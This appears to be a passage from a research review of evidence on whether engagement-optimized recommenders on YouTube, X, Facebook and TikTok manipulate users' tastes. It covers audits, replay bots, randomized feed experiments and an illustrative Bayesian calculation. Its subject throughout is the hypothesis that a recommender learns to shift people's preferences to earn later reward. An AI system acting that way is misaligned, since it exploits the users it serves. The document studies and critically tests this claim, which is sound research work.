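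Researchers could test this more directly by cloning an account with a history of watching climate videos, then having one copy like cooking videos and the other skip them. If climate videos came back for the copy that skipped cooking, the script's likes on cooking videos had been crowding them out. If they came back for neither copy, even though search turned up plenty of new ones, TikTok was probably suppressing them.

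Neither test would distinguish a recommender that offers easy content because people already like it from one that offers it so that they will come to like it. To tell the two apart, auditors could check whether the recommender keeps showing the kinds of videos that an account consistently skips. A myopic recommender should soon stop showing them, apart from occasional checks. One that was cultivating a taste for them might continue, especially with kinds of content that people tend to like more after repeated exposure. Sock puppets are well suited to measuring this persistence because their tastes don't change, but for the same reason auditors can't use them to learn which kinds of content people come to like.

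## Reading browsing logs and replayed user histories

Unlike sock puppets, the people in panel log studies can come to like what a platform shows them, and a change in their tastes should leave some trace in months or years of viewing data. The YouTube studies have focused on political videos, particularly far-right ones.

### Who watches extreme videos

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans between 2016 and 2019. In a typical month, about 0.05% of them got their YouTube news mainly from far-right channels. These viewers were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. Only 36% of far-right views came straight after another YouTube video, and 41% came from pages outside YouTube. For left-wing channels, 40% of views came straight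 after another YouTube video.

In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos appeared about as often at the start as at the end. Longer sessions also contained a smaller share of them. If recommendations pulled people towards the far right, these videos should have become more common as a session went on, because the recommender would have had more chances to influence what they watched.

This is good evidence against the idea that someone starts with a campaign speech and ends the evening watching white nationalists. It is much weaker evidence about slow change, because about 80% of sessions consisted of a single video. Also, if recommendations raised the far-right share of someone's viewing from 5% to 15% over 500 sessions, the average rise per session would be 0.02 percentage points, far too small to detect.

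In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) could also see what YouTube recommended, because their 1,181 American participants installed a browser extension that saved each video page. Between July and December 2020, 6% of participants watched something from an extremist channel, and 0.6% (about seven people in a sample of this size) accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. These heavy viewers spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube, compared with about 12 minutes for all participants.

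The researchers counted a "rabbit hole" whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and in 0.01% of video visits.

The definition leaves out anyone who had already changed. Someone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed to it would count in 2020 as seeking it out. In 2019, YouTube changed its recommender to show less of what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. Chen and colleagues accept that recommendations before this change may have introduced some people to extremist channels and increased their resentment of women and minorities, even before the 2018 survey measured it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), which reports experiments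 on people's attitudes, likewise notes that such panel findings don't rule out that recommendations helped introduce viewers to this content.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) combined a year of YouTube viewing with surveys of the same 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and August 2022. The surveys asked how willing people were to support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and immigration. By this measure, 158 people became substantially more extreme, and 52 of them had watched enough YouTube to analyse.

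The language in the videos these 52 people watched contained 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance than the language in videos watched by 286 people whose views had stayed about the same. But the anger in the 52 people's videos fell by roughly 30% between the first and last quarters of the year, while it rose by 11% in the comparison group. If YouTube had been showing the 52 people increasingly angry videos, the anger should have risen for them too. The videos might still have changed their views without getting angrier, as might anything they saw on other platforms, which the study didn't record.

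The evidence is weak either way. Participants answered questions on two issues, and the researchers used whichever answer had moved further towards extremism, so random variation alone would make some people look more extreme. The researchers also counted thousands of resampled videos as separate observations in their significance tests, so even a 0.2% change came out as significant, although it is based on only 52 people.

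### Replaying sixty videos

Bots that follow recommendations blindly often reach fringe content that real users seldom watch. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, use a simulation to explain the difference. Recommendations lead towards niche videos, but most people get little out of these videos and skip them, and the recommender may then show fewer of them. An audit that ignores what a person would choose can therefore greatly overstate how much fringe content that person will watch.

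In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues started from real histories, taking sequences of 120 videos from the desktop browsing of panel members between October 2021 and December 2022. For each sequence, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed only recommendations for 60 videos, each by a different rule. The experiment repeated most of its 125 histories two or three times. Of these histories, 93 came from people whose news viewing leaned heavily to the far right.

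Each video took the partisan score of its channel, with positive scores to the right. The scores average 0 and have a standard deviation of 0.08, and anything above 0.16 counts as far right. The researchers then defined

preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the bot's videos

A positive result means that the person went on to watch more right-wing videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

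| How the bot chose | Estimated preference | Added by each far-right video in the first 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Top sidebar video ("up next") | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar video | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The estimates in the middle column are baselines from a regression, not simple averages. Even the largest is modest, at about 60% of a standard deviation. The gap was much wider for committed viewers. With 20 far-right videos among the first 60, the up-next figure rises by about 0.06. Centrist users and their bots differed little. An experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results, as did one in which the bots of the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels. When the researchers scored videos by popularity instead of partisanship, they found no consistent effect.

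The gap didn't change significantly over the 60 videos, and the sock puppets of Haroon and colleagues also encountered only slightly more extreme videos further along. But the gap's reported change per video, 0.000, could be rounded from a figure as large as 0.0005 in either direction. Over 60 videos, that would add up to 0.03, about as much as the whole up-next gap. The reported figure also measures change in the difference between user and bot, so it would be zero if both moved to the right at the same speed.

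A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user starts watching different videos. Bots replayed 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar was recommending the sort of content a centrist would get. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took even longer to change, but the sidebar changed just as fast.

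The sidebar therefore showed none of the persistence that might indicate a recommender is cultivating a taste. The homepage showed a little, but the effect of longer histories suggests a simpler explanation, that the homepage gives more weight than the sidebar to what an account watched some time ago.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, since at least 2019, what people watch on YouTube has mostly reflected their own preferences, and that recommendations have had, if anything, a moderating effect. They think popular accounts of widespread manipulation by algorithms are overstated. They acknowledge that they can't recreate YouTube as it was before 2019, that their histories come only from desktop computers, and that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

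The bots' accounts also started empty, and a history of 60 videos replaced what may have been years of viewing. Because the homepage responds to longer histories, a far-right viewer's real homepage may be more partisan than the bot's, so the homepage figure of 0.047 could be too high.

### A preference with a history

The paper calls the user's preferences "intrinsic" and "exogenous", meaning they come from outside the recommender. But the panel members had used YouTube and seen its recommendations before the first replayed video. If those recommendations had changed their tastes, the experiment's measure of their preferences would include that change.

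Dana is an invented viewer whose homepage always offers ten videos, nine with a partisan score of 0.04 and one with a score of 0.24. When she joins YouTube, she picks the partisan video 5% of the time, so her viewing averages 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.05. Over several years, seeing and sometimes watching partisan videos gives her a taste for them. She now picks the partisan video 30% of the time, which raises her average to 0.10. A bot that chooses at random from the same homepage picks the partisan video 10% of the time and averages 0.06.

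| | Dana's average | Bot's average | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she joins | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| Years later | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Over the long run, the recommendations raised Dana's partisanship by 0.05, enough to move her from the study's centrist category to its right-wing one. Yet researchers who replay her recent history will report that recommendations moderate her viewing by 0.04. Their subtraction is correct, and a bot that follows the recommendations does watch videos that are less partisan than the ones Dana watches.

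The table would look the same if Dana's brother or cable news had changed her mind. The experiment starts after the change, so it can't distinguish between these causes. This gap in the inference isn't evidence that YouTube has shifted anyone's tastes.

Also, neither kind of bot shows what a person would watch without recommendations. The user's second 60 videos include some that YouTube recommended, so the experiment compares a person choosing from recommendations and other sources with a bot that accepts recommendations by a fixed rule. Even if Dana would never have found the partisan videos without her homepage, the experiment counts her choosing them entirely as preference.

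*From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes a loop with three links. What people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. The bots use realistic histories to test the first link carefully, but like sock puppets, they can't test whether what people see affects what they think.

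The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion. Given what these people had recently watched, YouTube's recommendations in early 2023 were, on average, no more partisan than what they went on to choose. This counts against the idea that the feed keeps recommending videos more partisan than its most partisan viewers would choose themselves, but it doesn't establish how those viewers became partisan.

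### Bursts of partisan viewing

In the 2016–2019 panel, some people watched four or more far-right videos in one session. Afterwards, their far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds a day relative to similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. Hosseinmardi and colleagues warned that these sessions might not have caused the rise, since people who watch that many far-right videos in one session may already have become more interested in them.

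The replay experiment revisited this question using histories whose first 60 videos ended in a burst of partisan viewing. The gap between the user and the bots was wider after longer far-right bursts. The researchers infer that a burst predicts more partisan viewing because it signals a change in the user's preferences, not because the recommender responds by offering more of the same.

The second half of that inference is well supported, since the bots had watched the same burst and their recommendations didn't keep up with the user. The first half leaves out the possibility that the burst changed the user. Suppose autoplay serves Dana four far-right videos in a row, and she enjoys them and looks for more, while the bot goes back to following recommendations. The gap between what she watches and what the bot watches widens, as it would if she had already changed and gone looking for those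 four videos. The comparison begins after the burst, so it can't show whether YouTube caused the burst or how watching it affected her.

### How large a hidden shift could be

Defenders of the moderation finding can reply that Dana is invented and that the panel data make a large shift of this kind unlikely. If recommendations had been drawing many people to the far right before 2019, the far-right audience should have grown, but in the panel it shrank slightly after peaking at the end of 2016. People who switched between kinds of political channel also moved from right to left more often than the reverse. This is the most relevant evidence available because it covers the years when a hidden shift would have had to happen.

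Chen and colleagues' survey data suggest the same for a slightly later period. Participants' racial resentment scores in 2018 and 2020 correlated at 0.92, and their hostile sexism scores at 0.79. Most people therefore kept roughly the same position relative to everyone else, although a correlation would not detect a shift that affected everyone equally.

The far-right share of all YouTube viewing time in the panel rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019, even though the far-right audience didn't grow. A small group apparently spent more time watching far-right videos, but the logs can't show whether recommendations had increased their interest.

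The match between people's YouTube viewing and their reading elsewhere is also weak evidence that their tastes began outside YouTube. Someone whose tastes have changed should choose different websites as well as different videos, wherever the change began. The match does make it less likely that YouTube is pressing far-right videos on people with no interest in them, and it suggests other places where the taste could have started, such as the right-wing news sites that some viewers had visited just before watching. But people often reach ordinary channels from other sites too. In the 2020 data, 47% of views of extremist videos came from other sites, compared with 41% for ordinary channels.

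Browsing other sites can also influence what YouTube recommends. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) reports preliminary results from 100 sock puppets that read articles on news sites and then returned to YouTube. The recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims in a browser that allowed tracking, but not in one that blocked it. Some of the match between what people read and what they watch may therefore arise because the recommender uses their reading to choose videos for them.

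The flat audience figures and the match with outside reading make it unlikely that YouTube moved a large part of its American audience to the far right. A large shift in a few people is much harder to rule out. Stray and colleagues note that recommenders may have small effects on most people and large ones on a few, or effects that build up slowly, and that both are hard to observe in research. The replay experiment had only 17 histories from the heaviest far-right viewers, and it found the most moderation for them. But people who watch that much YouTube have probably also seen the most recommendations, so they are the group for whom it is least safe to assume that earlier recommendations didn't shape their present tastes.

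## Finding evidence on what people want, not what they are shown

Researchers can't tell from browsing logs and replayed histories whether YouTube or her brother changed Dana's tastes. They can isolate the effect of recommendations by randomly assigning people to different ones and then measuring how the people change. Several teams have done this, some on imitation sites and some on real platforms. Most measured political opinions, though, and changing those would increase engagement only indirectly.

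### Four things a feed can change

Suppose Dana's homepage offers her the same right-wing commentator every day for two months. She may come to think the minimum wage should be lower, which is a change in political attitude. She may discover that his videos are funnier than their titles suggest, which changes her beliefs about what is available. She may start opening YouTube at breakfast, which is a change in her habits of use. Or her taste in content may change, so that she enjoys political argument more than the gardening videos she used to pick, even though she has learned nothing new about either.

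The manipulation theory is about tastes. A recommender rewarded for clicks gains from changing Dana's opinion of the minimum wage only if that opinion affects what she clicks on. Russell's argument involves politics only because he expects people with extreme views to click more predictably. So a study that finds no change in attitudes doesn't rule out a change in tastes, and a study that does find a change in attitudes hasn't shown that it led to more clicks.

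Habits are a harder case. A system rewarded for return visits gains from Dana's breakfast routine, and if she is choosing between YouTube and the newspaper, the routine is a kind of preference. But the routine doesn't make it easier to choose videos for her, which is what Russell's mechanism requires.

### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, by Naijia Liu and colleagues, reports four experiments on 8,883 Americans recruited between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later, on a site built to look like YouTube, they watched an opening video on the issue, chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos, which took 23 minutes on average. Then they answered the questions again.

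The researchers rearranged recommendations from YouTube. In the slanted version, three of the four recommended videos took the same side as the one just watched, compared with two in the balanced version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from either side at random.

The slanted version changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, the share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. People picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points towards the side of their opening video, so the change in the videos offered is enough to explain these figures.

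Liu and colleagues scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and found that they hardly moved. The first three experiments were large enough to detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and most comparisons showed no detectable shift. Both exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video to the right by 0.05. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the largest effect compatible with the data was 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on every five-point question.

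The measure could detect persuasion. Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Moderates' opinions depended on which side the videos took, but rising extremity had no detectable effect on anyone.

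This is strong evidence against large, immediate effects on familiar political issues. The 23 minutes of exposure was long for this kind of research. The researchers reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in one journal and found a median of 101 seconds. But 23 minutes is very short compared with the months over which a recommender might shape a taste, and the two versions differed by only one video in four. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiments can't rule out slow effects or large effects on a few susceptible people. The experiments also ended with a survey, whereas to measure tastes the researchers would have had to offer everyone the same new set of videos and record what they chose.

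In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when recommendations were slanted, a gain for a recommender that maximizes engagement. In another, slanted recommendations cut viewing by 4.9 minutes among moderates who started with a conservative video. The researchers suggest that the "moderates" in their samples leaned liberal. If so, the gain, which appeared within a single session, came from giving people more of what they already liked, as zdgroff had argued.

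### Switching a real feed off and on

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on a real platform. During the 2020 US election, the researchers worked with Meta to move a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The study included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes over three months. Related experiments at Meta, which limited reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

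This result does not rule out that the algorithm influenced people's politics. Most participants had used an algorithmic feed for years. If it had influenced them early on, and the influence lasted, removing it for three months would not reveal that influence.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The researchers compared each group with people who kept their usual feed.

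Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on policy and current events. The shift on an index of all these questions was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between the parties didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

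The result for people who already used the algorithm also limits how far we can extrapolate the effect. If the algorithm kept moving people by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, those who stayed on it should have diverged from those who left. On the same index, the two groups finished about 0.02 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the shift therefore probably happens early, although the difference may also be small because those who left kept seeing some of the same content from accounts they already followed.

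Gauthier and colleagues think these accounts explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. Among people new to the algorithm, 11.7% ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the new users had gone back to their chronological feeds, they would have found about 60% more posts from conservative accounts there. People who left the algorithm mostly kept following the same accounts. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the researchers are inferring from two different groups that its effect persists. The groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, and may differ in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.

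The accounts people follow reflect their tastes more directly than their answers about Ukraine do. But a chronological feed shows posts only from accounts the user already follows, so the algorithm may have introduced people to commentators they would have followed earlier had they known about them. The experiment can't distinguish this from a new taste for conservative commentary.

The study offers a good example of influence that the recommender may not have been selected to produce. The ranking code that X had published a few months earlier scored posts only on predicted immediate responses, so it didn't reward the system for moving users to the right. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and a larger share of them were conservative. A myopic recommender that favours popular posts could have shifted opinions this way without gaining anything from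 the shift.

### Re-ranking for less hostility

Two other experiments used browser extensions to change the order of posts without the platforms' help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For ten days, 1,256 participants saw either more or fewer of these posts. Participants rated each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of the posts made their ratings of the opposing party about 2 points warmer.

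*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. The test compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives that, for example, favoured constructive posts or added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing one by 1.5 points, and reduced an overall index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The study found no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy with the other side.

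The effects on engagement are more relevant to the manipulation theory. Participants with the less hostile feed spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X, while their time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2. If X's ranking kept people hostile because hostility kept them on the site, they should have spent less time on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers and attitudes barely moved, so this is weak evidence about how much a platform gains from hostility. It does suggest that X's ranking was not maximizing the time users spent on the site.

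| Change to recommendations | Length | Participants | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More one-sided videos on an imitation YouTube | About 23 minutes | 8,883 recruited | Mostly none, at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | Over 20,000 on each | None detected |
| Algorithm on at X | Seven weeks | 1,206 | 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
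| Algorithm off at X | Seven weeks | 3,759 | None detected |
| Fewer hostile posts on X | Ten days | 1,256 | Ratings of the opposing party about 2 points warmer |
| Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Six months | 9,386 | Gap between ratings of own and opposing party 1.5 points smaller |

### What people expect to enjoy

Experiments on films and television come closer to measuring tastes. In laboratory studies published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues had people watch a television programme and then rate it. Before rating it, some participants saw a made-up score presented as a recommender's personal prediction for them. High predictions raised ratings and low ones lowered them.

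This makes a recommender look better than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars and the system predicts four. If seeing the prediction raises the viewer's rating to 3.4, the measured error falls from 1 star to 0.6, although the system knows no more about the viewer. The viewer has become easier to predict, which is the gain Russell describes. But the participants rated the programmes immediately, so the studies don't show a lasting change in taste. People may only have adjusted how they used the scale. The same group later found that displayed ratings also changed how much people would pay for songs, which is harder to explain as a change in how they used the scale.

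Guy Aridor and colleagues ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by university researchers. They randomized which films the site recommended to each user, and asked users how much they expected to enjoy films they hadn't seen and how sure they were. Users were more likely to watch a recommended film than one the researchers had merely brought to their attention, so recommendations did more than make people aware of films. Recommendations also changed what users expected of the films, and these expectations helped to explain what users watched.

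A user in this experiment might pick a thriller that they would have passed over a month earlier, from the same list, because they now expect it to be good, even though they like thrillers no more than before. Offering people the same choices before and after is not quite enough to isolate a change in taste, because beliefs affect choices too. The researchers also need to know what people expect of each item, or to use items that people have already tried. Google's experiment on ads blindness had the same limitation.

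### Habits that outlast their cause

The best evidence on habits comes from an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published in 2022. They paid a randomly chosen group to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. During those weeks, the group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used them 19 minutes a day less, about a third of the original reduction. In the three weeks after that, the difference was 12 minutes, about a fifth.

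If using less now leads people to use less later, using more now should lead them to use more later. A recommender whose reward covered several weeks would then gain from building a habit, and Kuaishou's retention system, with its horizon of about 20 visits, might capture part of that gain. The experiment shows that this incentive is probably real. But because it varied payments and not recommendations, it provides little evidence on whether any recommender has learned to act on the incentive or whether the habit changes what people like to watch.

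### Failing preferences without changing them

An engagement-based ranking can show people things they say they don't want even if it has never changed their preferences. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023: the first ten that the platform's algorithm would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed. Each user then rated both sets in a random order, without knowing in advance which ranking had supplied them. Because the same person rated both sets at nearly the same time, a shift in their preferences can't explain differences between the two sets of ratings.

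Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred those in the chronological feed, by 0.18.

If Twitter had moulded its users to want the political content it served them, they should have been happier with it. But a recommender rewarded for engagement needs people to react, whether or not they approve, so users might have learned over several years to answer every insult while still wishing the insults would stop. The ratings can't rule this out, but they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that people already reacted strongly to hostile tweets and the ranking counted those reactions.

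The tweets the algorithm selected also left people feeling worse about the other political side immediately after reading them. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether such effects last.

### When the recommender changes and the user doesn't

When engagement rises, the recommender may have learned more about its users' preferences or it may have changed them. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) proposes distinguishing the two by comparing users' choices with an estimate of their initial preferences. In its tests on synthetic and real datasets, click rates sometimes rose because the recommender got users to choose documents they had not initially favoured. This comparison is much harder on a live platform, because the initial preferences are unknown and the recommender keeps learning during the experiment.

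The platform campaign in Luo, Yao and Zhang's *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how misleading the result can be. In the spring of 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform recorded 28 celebrities telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of its users, stopping for each user after one reminder. The paper compares 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

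The reminders backfired. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after it ended, their night use was still 3.6% higher. On their own, these figures suggest a new late-night habit or a lasting taste for celebrity videos.

Luo, Yao and Zhang could check what had changed because they had data on both the recommendations and the viewing. They split viewing in each of 38 content categories into two parts:

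videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

In the recommended part of people's feeds, the platform now gave a larger share to categories that celebrity fans tend to see, such as games and anime, and a smaller share to books and cars. The more closely a category was linked to celebrity entertainment before the campaign, the more its share tended to grow. The share of recommended videos that people played did not follow this pattern. If the reminders had given people a new taste for celebrities and related subjects, the share they played should have risen most in those categories.

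Most likely, some users had always liked celebrity videos but had rarely been offered any. The campaign prompted the recommender to offer one, and the users responded. The recommender then updated its estimate of their tastes, even though the tastes themselves may have stayed the same.

People also became more likely to play what the platform recommended in almost every category. On a dashboard, these users would seem to have become easier to satisfy, as Russell's argument predicts. Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender had instead become better at picking videos within each category. They can't fully rule out that the campaign made people fonder of the app as a whole, but viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same.

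Some of their other evidence is weaker. They report that the recommender's adjustment was largest for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 16% of the treated group received a reminder because of the experiment, so the overall increase implies that one short video nearly doubled those people's night use. The estimate may be right, but it would be good to see it replicated on another platform before relying on the exact figures.

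The same problem could affect other behavioural evidence. In the experiment that paid people to use social media less, the apps had less recent data on those people when the payments stopped. Some of the lasting reduction may have come from staler recommendations rather than a weaker habit. Surveys like those in the X experiment avoid this problem because they measure people's views directly, not through a recommender's model of them, but they mostly cover politics.

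### Influence without evidence of selection

Exposure has the firmest support of the four claims in the manipulation argument. Changing a ranking reliably changes what people see, and often what they watch. Influence also has direct support, if political attitudes count as preferences. The clearest effect is the shift of 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks on X's algorithm. That result comes from one platform in one summer, and the experiments at Meta found no comparable effect from removing an algorithm that people had long been using.

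None of these experiments shows that recommendations cause a lasting change in people's tastes in content, the preferences that matter most to the theory. The closest results are the new accounts that people followed on X and the altered ratings in the laboratory, but both can be explained without a change in taste. The evidence is missing partly because hardly anyone has looked for it. None of the studies measured what people would choose from the same familiar items before and after months of different recommendations.

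No experiment on people directly supports selection or direction. To test selection, researchers would have to vary what the recommender is rewarded for and then measure its users. Ie and colleagues varied the reward by testing a longer horizon at YouTube for three weeks, but they did not measure users. The academic experiments measured users, but compared feeds without varying how far ahead a recommender planned.

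## Working out how far an audit should change the conclusion

Without a direct test of selection, much of the argument over Russell's claim still rests on feed audits. An audit that finds weak drift counts against the claim only if a manipulative recommender is less likely than other kinds to produce weak drift. The less likely it is by comparison, the more the audit should lower confidence in the claim.

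### Three kinds of recommender

A deployed recommender could have little effect on preferences. It could optimize only for immediate reward but still shift preferences, because people come to like what it shows them and it then adapts to their new tastes. Or it could have learned to shift preferences because doing so brings later reward, as Russell claims.

If recommendations have little effect on what people want, the feed should settle once the recommender has learned an account's interests, so weak drift is the most likely result. Strong like-minded drift is still quite possible, because this learning can take a while and the resulting feed may be one-sided. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content but may have reinforced echo chambers. A feed may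 also drift to popular content if the recommender has little data on an account or few videos on the account's subject.

Feedback makes strong like-minded drift more likely. Facebook's (2021) summary of research by Kalimeris and colleagues describes a simulation in which the platform made problematic content rarer for everyone. The recommender still became more and more likely to show it to users who somewhat liked it at the start. In a sock-puppet audit, feedback should make less difference, because a puppet's tastes can't grow stronger.

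A recommender that has learned to shift preferences could produce any of these results. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. A platform may have more content that suits some preferences, or people who feel strongly about a subject may engage more. In the first case, the recommender gains by moving people towards subjects with plenty of videos, and in the second by making them more committed to one subject. If the recommender shifts preferences slowly, or only in a few susceptible users, an audit will probably find weak drift.

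A manipulative recommender could also show people content they disagree with, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did. Pecher and colleagues mention an audit from around the 2024 US presidential election in which TikTok pushed accounts towards right-leaning videos, including accounts seeded with left-leaning videos. This looks a little like the middle stage of the simulated strategy. But the simulated recommender treated both sides alike, whereas on TikTok left-leaning accounts saw more of the opposing side than right-leaning accounts did. A plentiful supply of popular right-leaning videos would explain that difference at least as well as manipulation would.

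The following probabilities are invented, but roughly match these judgements. The starting beliefs are invented too.

| Hypothesis | Starting belief | Weak drift | Strong like-minded drift | Drift to popular content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little effect on preferences | 35% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Myopic, but shifts preferences through feedback | 35% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Has learned to shift preferences for later reward | 30% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

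### From 30% to 27%

Drift to popular content doesn't make a feed more like-minded, so it can count as weak drift in this calculation. Weak drift then has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 under learned manipulation. Under the other two hypotheses it has probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65, which average 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new belief in learned manipulation after an audit finds weak drift:

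(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.67 ≈ 27%

Suppose we audit 100 platforms, 30 of which have manipulative recommenders. The audits find weak drift on 18 of those 30 and on 49 of the other 70. Of the 67 platforms with weak drift, 18, or about 27%, have manipulative recommenders.

Finding strong drift doesn't change the belief in learned manipulation much either. Strong drift has a probability of 0.4 under learned manipulation and 0.3 otherwise, so the belief rises to 0.12 / 0.33, or about 36%. Belief in the feedback hypothesis also rises, from 35% to 37%, which leaves the two explanations about equally likely.

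Suppose a different test finds nothing 20% of the time when a recommender has learned to manipulate people, and 90% of the time when it hasn't. A null result would lower belief in manipulation from 30% to 0.06 / 0.69, or about 9%. A positive result would instead raise it to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. A much larger audit of the usual kind can't achieve this, because measuring drift more precisely doesn't make it a better sign of manipulation.

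### Changing the inputs

People who start with very different beliefs will still disagree after an audit, and may still disagree after the better test:

| Starting belief in learned manipulation | Audit finds weak drift | Audit finds strong drift | Better test finds nothing | Better test is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 7% | 1% | 30% |
| 30% | 27% | 36% | 9% | 77% |
| 70% | 67% | 76% | 34% | 95% |

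The audit's effect also depends on how likely one thinks a manipulative recommender is to produce weak drift, and much of the argument over audits is about this probability. Someone who takes Russell's political examples literally might expect strong drift nine times out of ten, which leaves a probability of 0.1 for weak drift. Finding weak drift would then cut their belief in manipulation from 30% to about 6%. Someone who thinks manipulation would leave no particular trace in a feed would put the probability of weak drift at 0.7, the same as without manipulation, and stay at 30%.

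Repeating the audit helps only if the repetitions are independent. Ten independent audits that all found weak drift would lower belief from 30% to about 8%, slightly further than a null result on the better test would. But audits of YouTube and TikTok have many of the same limitations. If manipulation works too slowly for one two-week audit to detect, nine more will probably miss it too.

Finding out the recommender's horizon could change the conclusion more than any of these audits. Suppose there is an even chance that a platform's recommender counts reward over several weeks. Suppose also that the probability of learned manipulation is 55% if it does and 5% if it doesn't, with the 5% there because A/B tests might still select for manipulation. The overall probability is then 30%, and finding out the horizon would move it to 55% or 5%.

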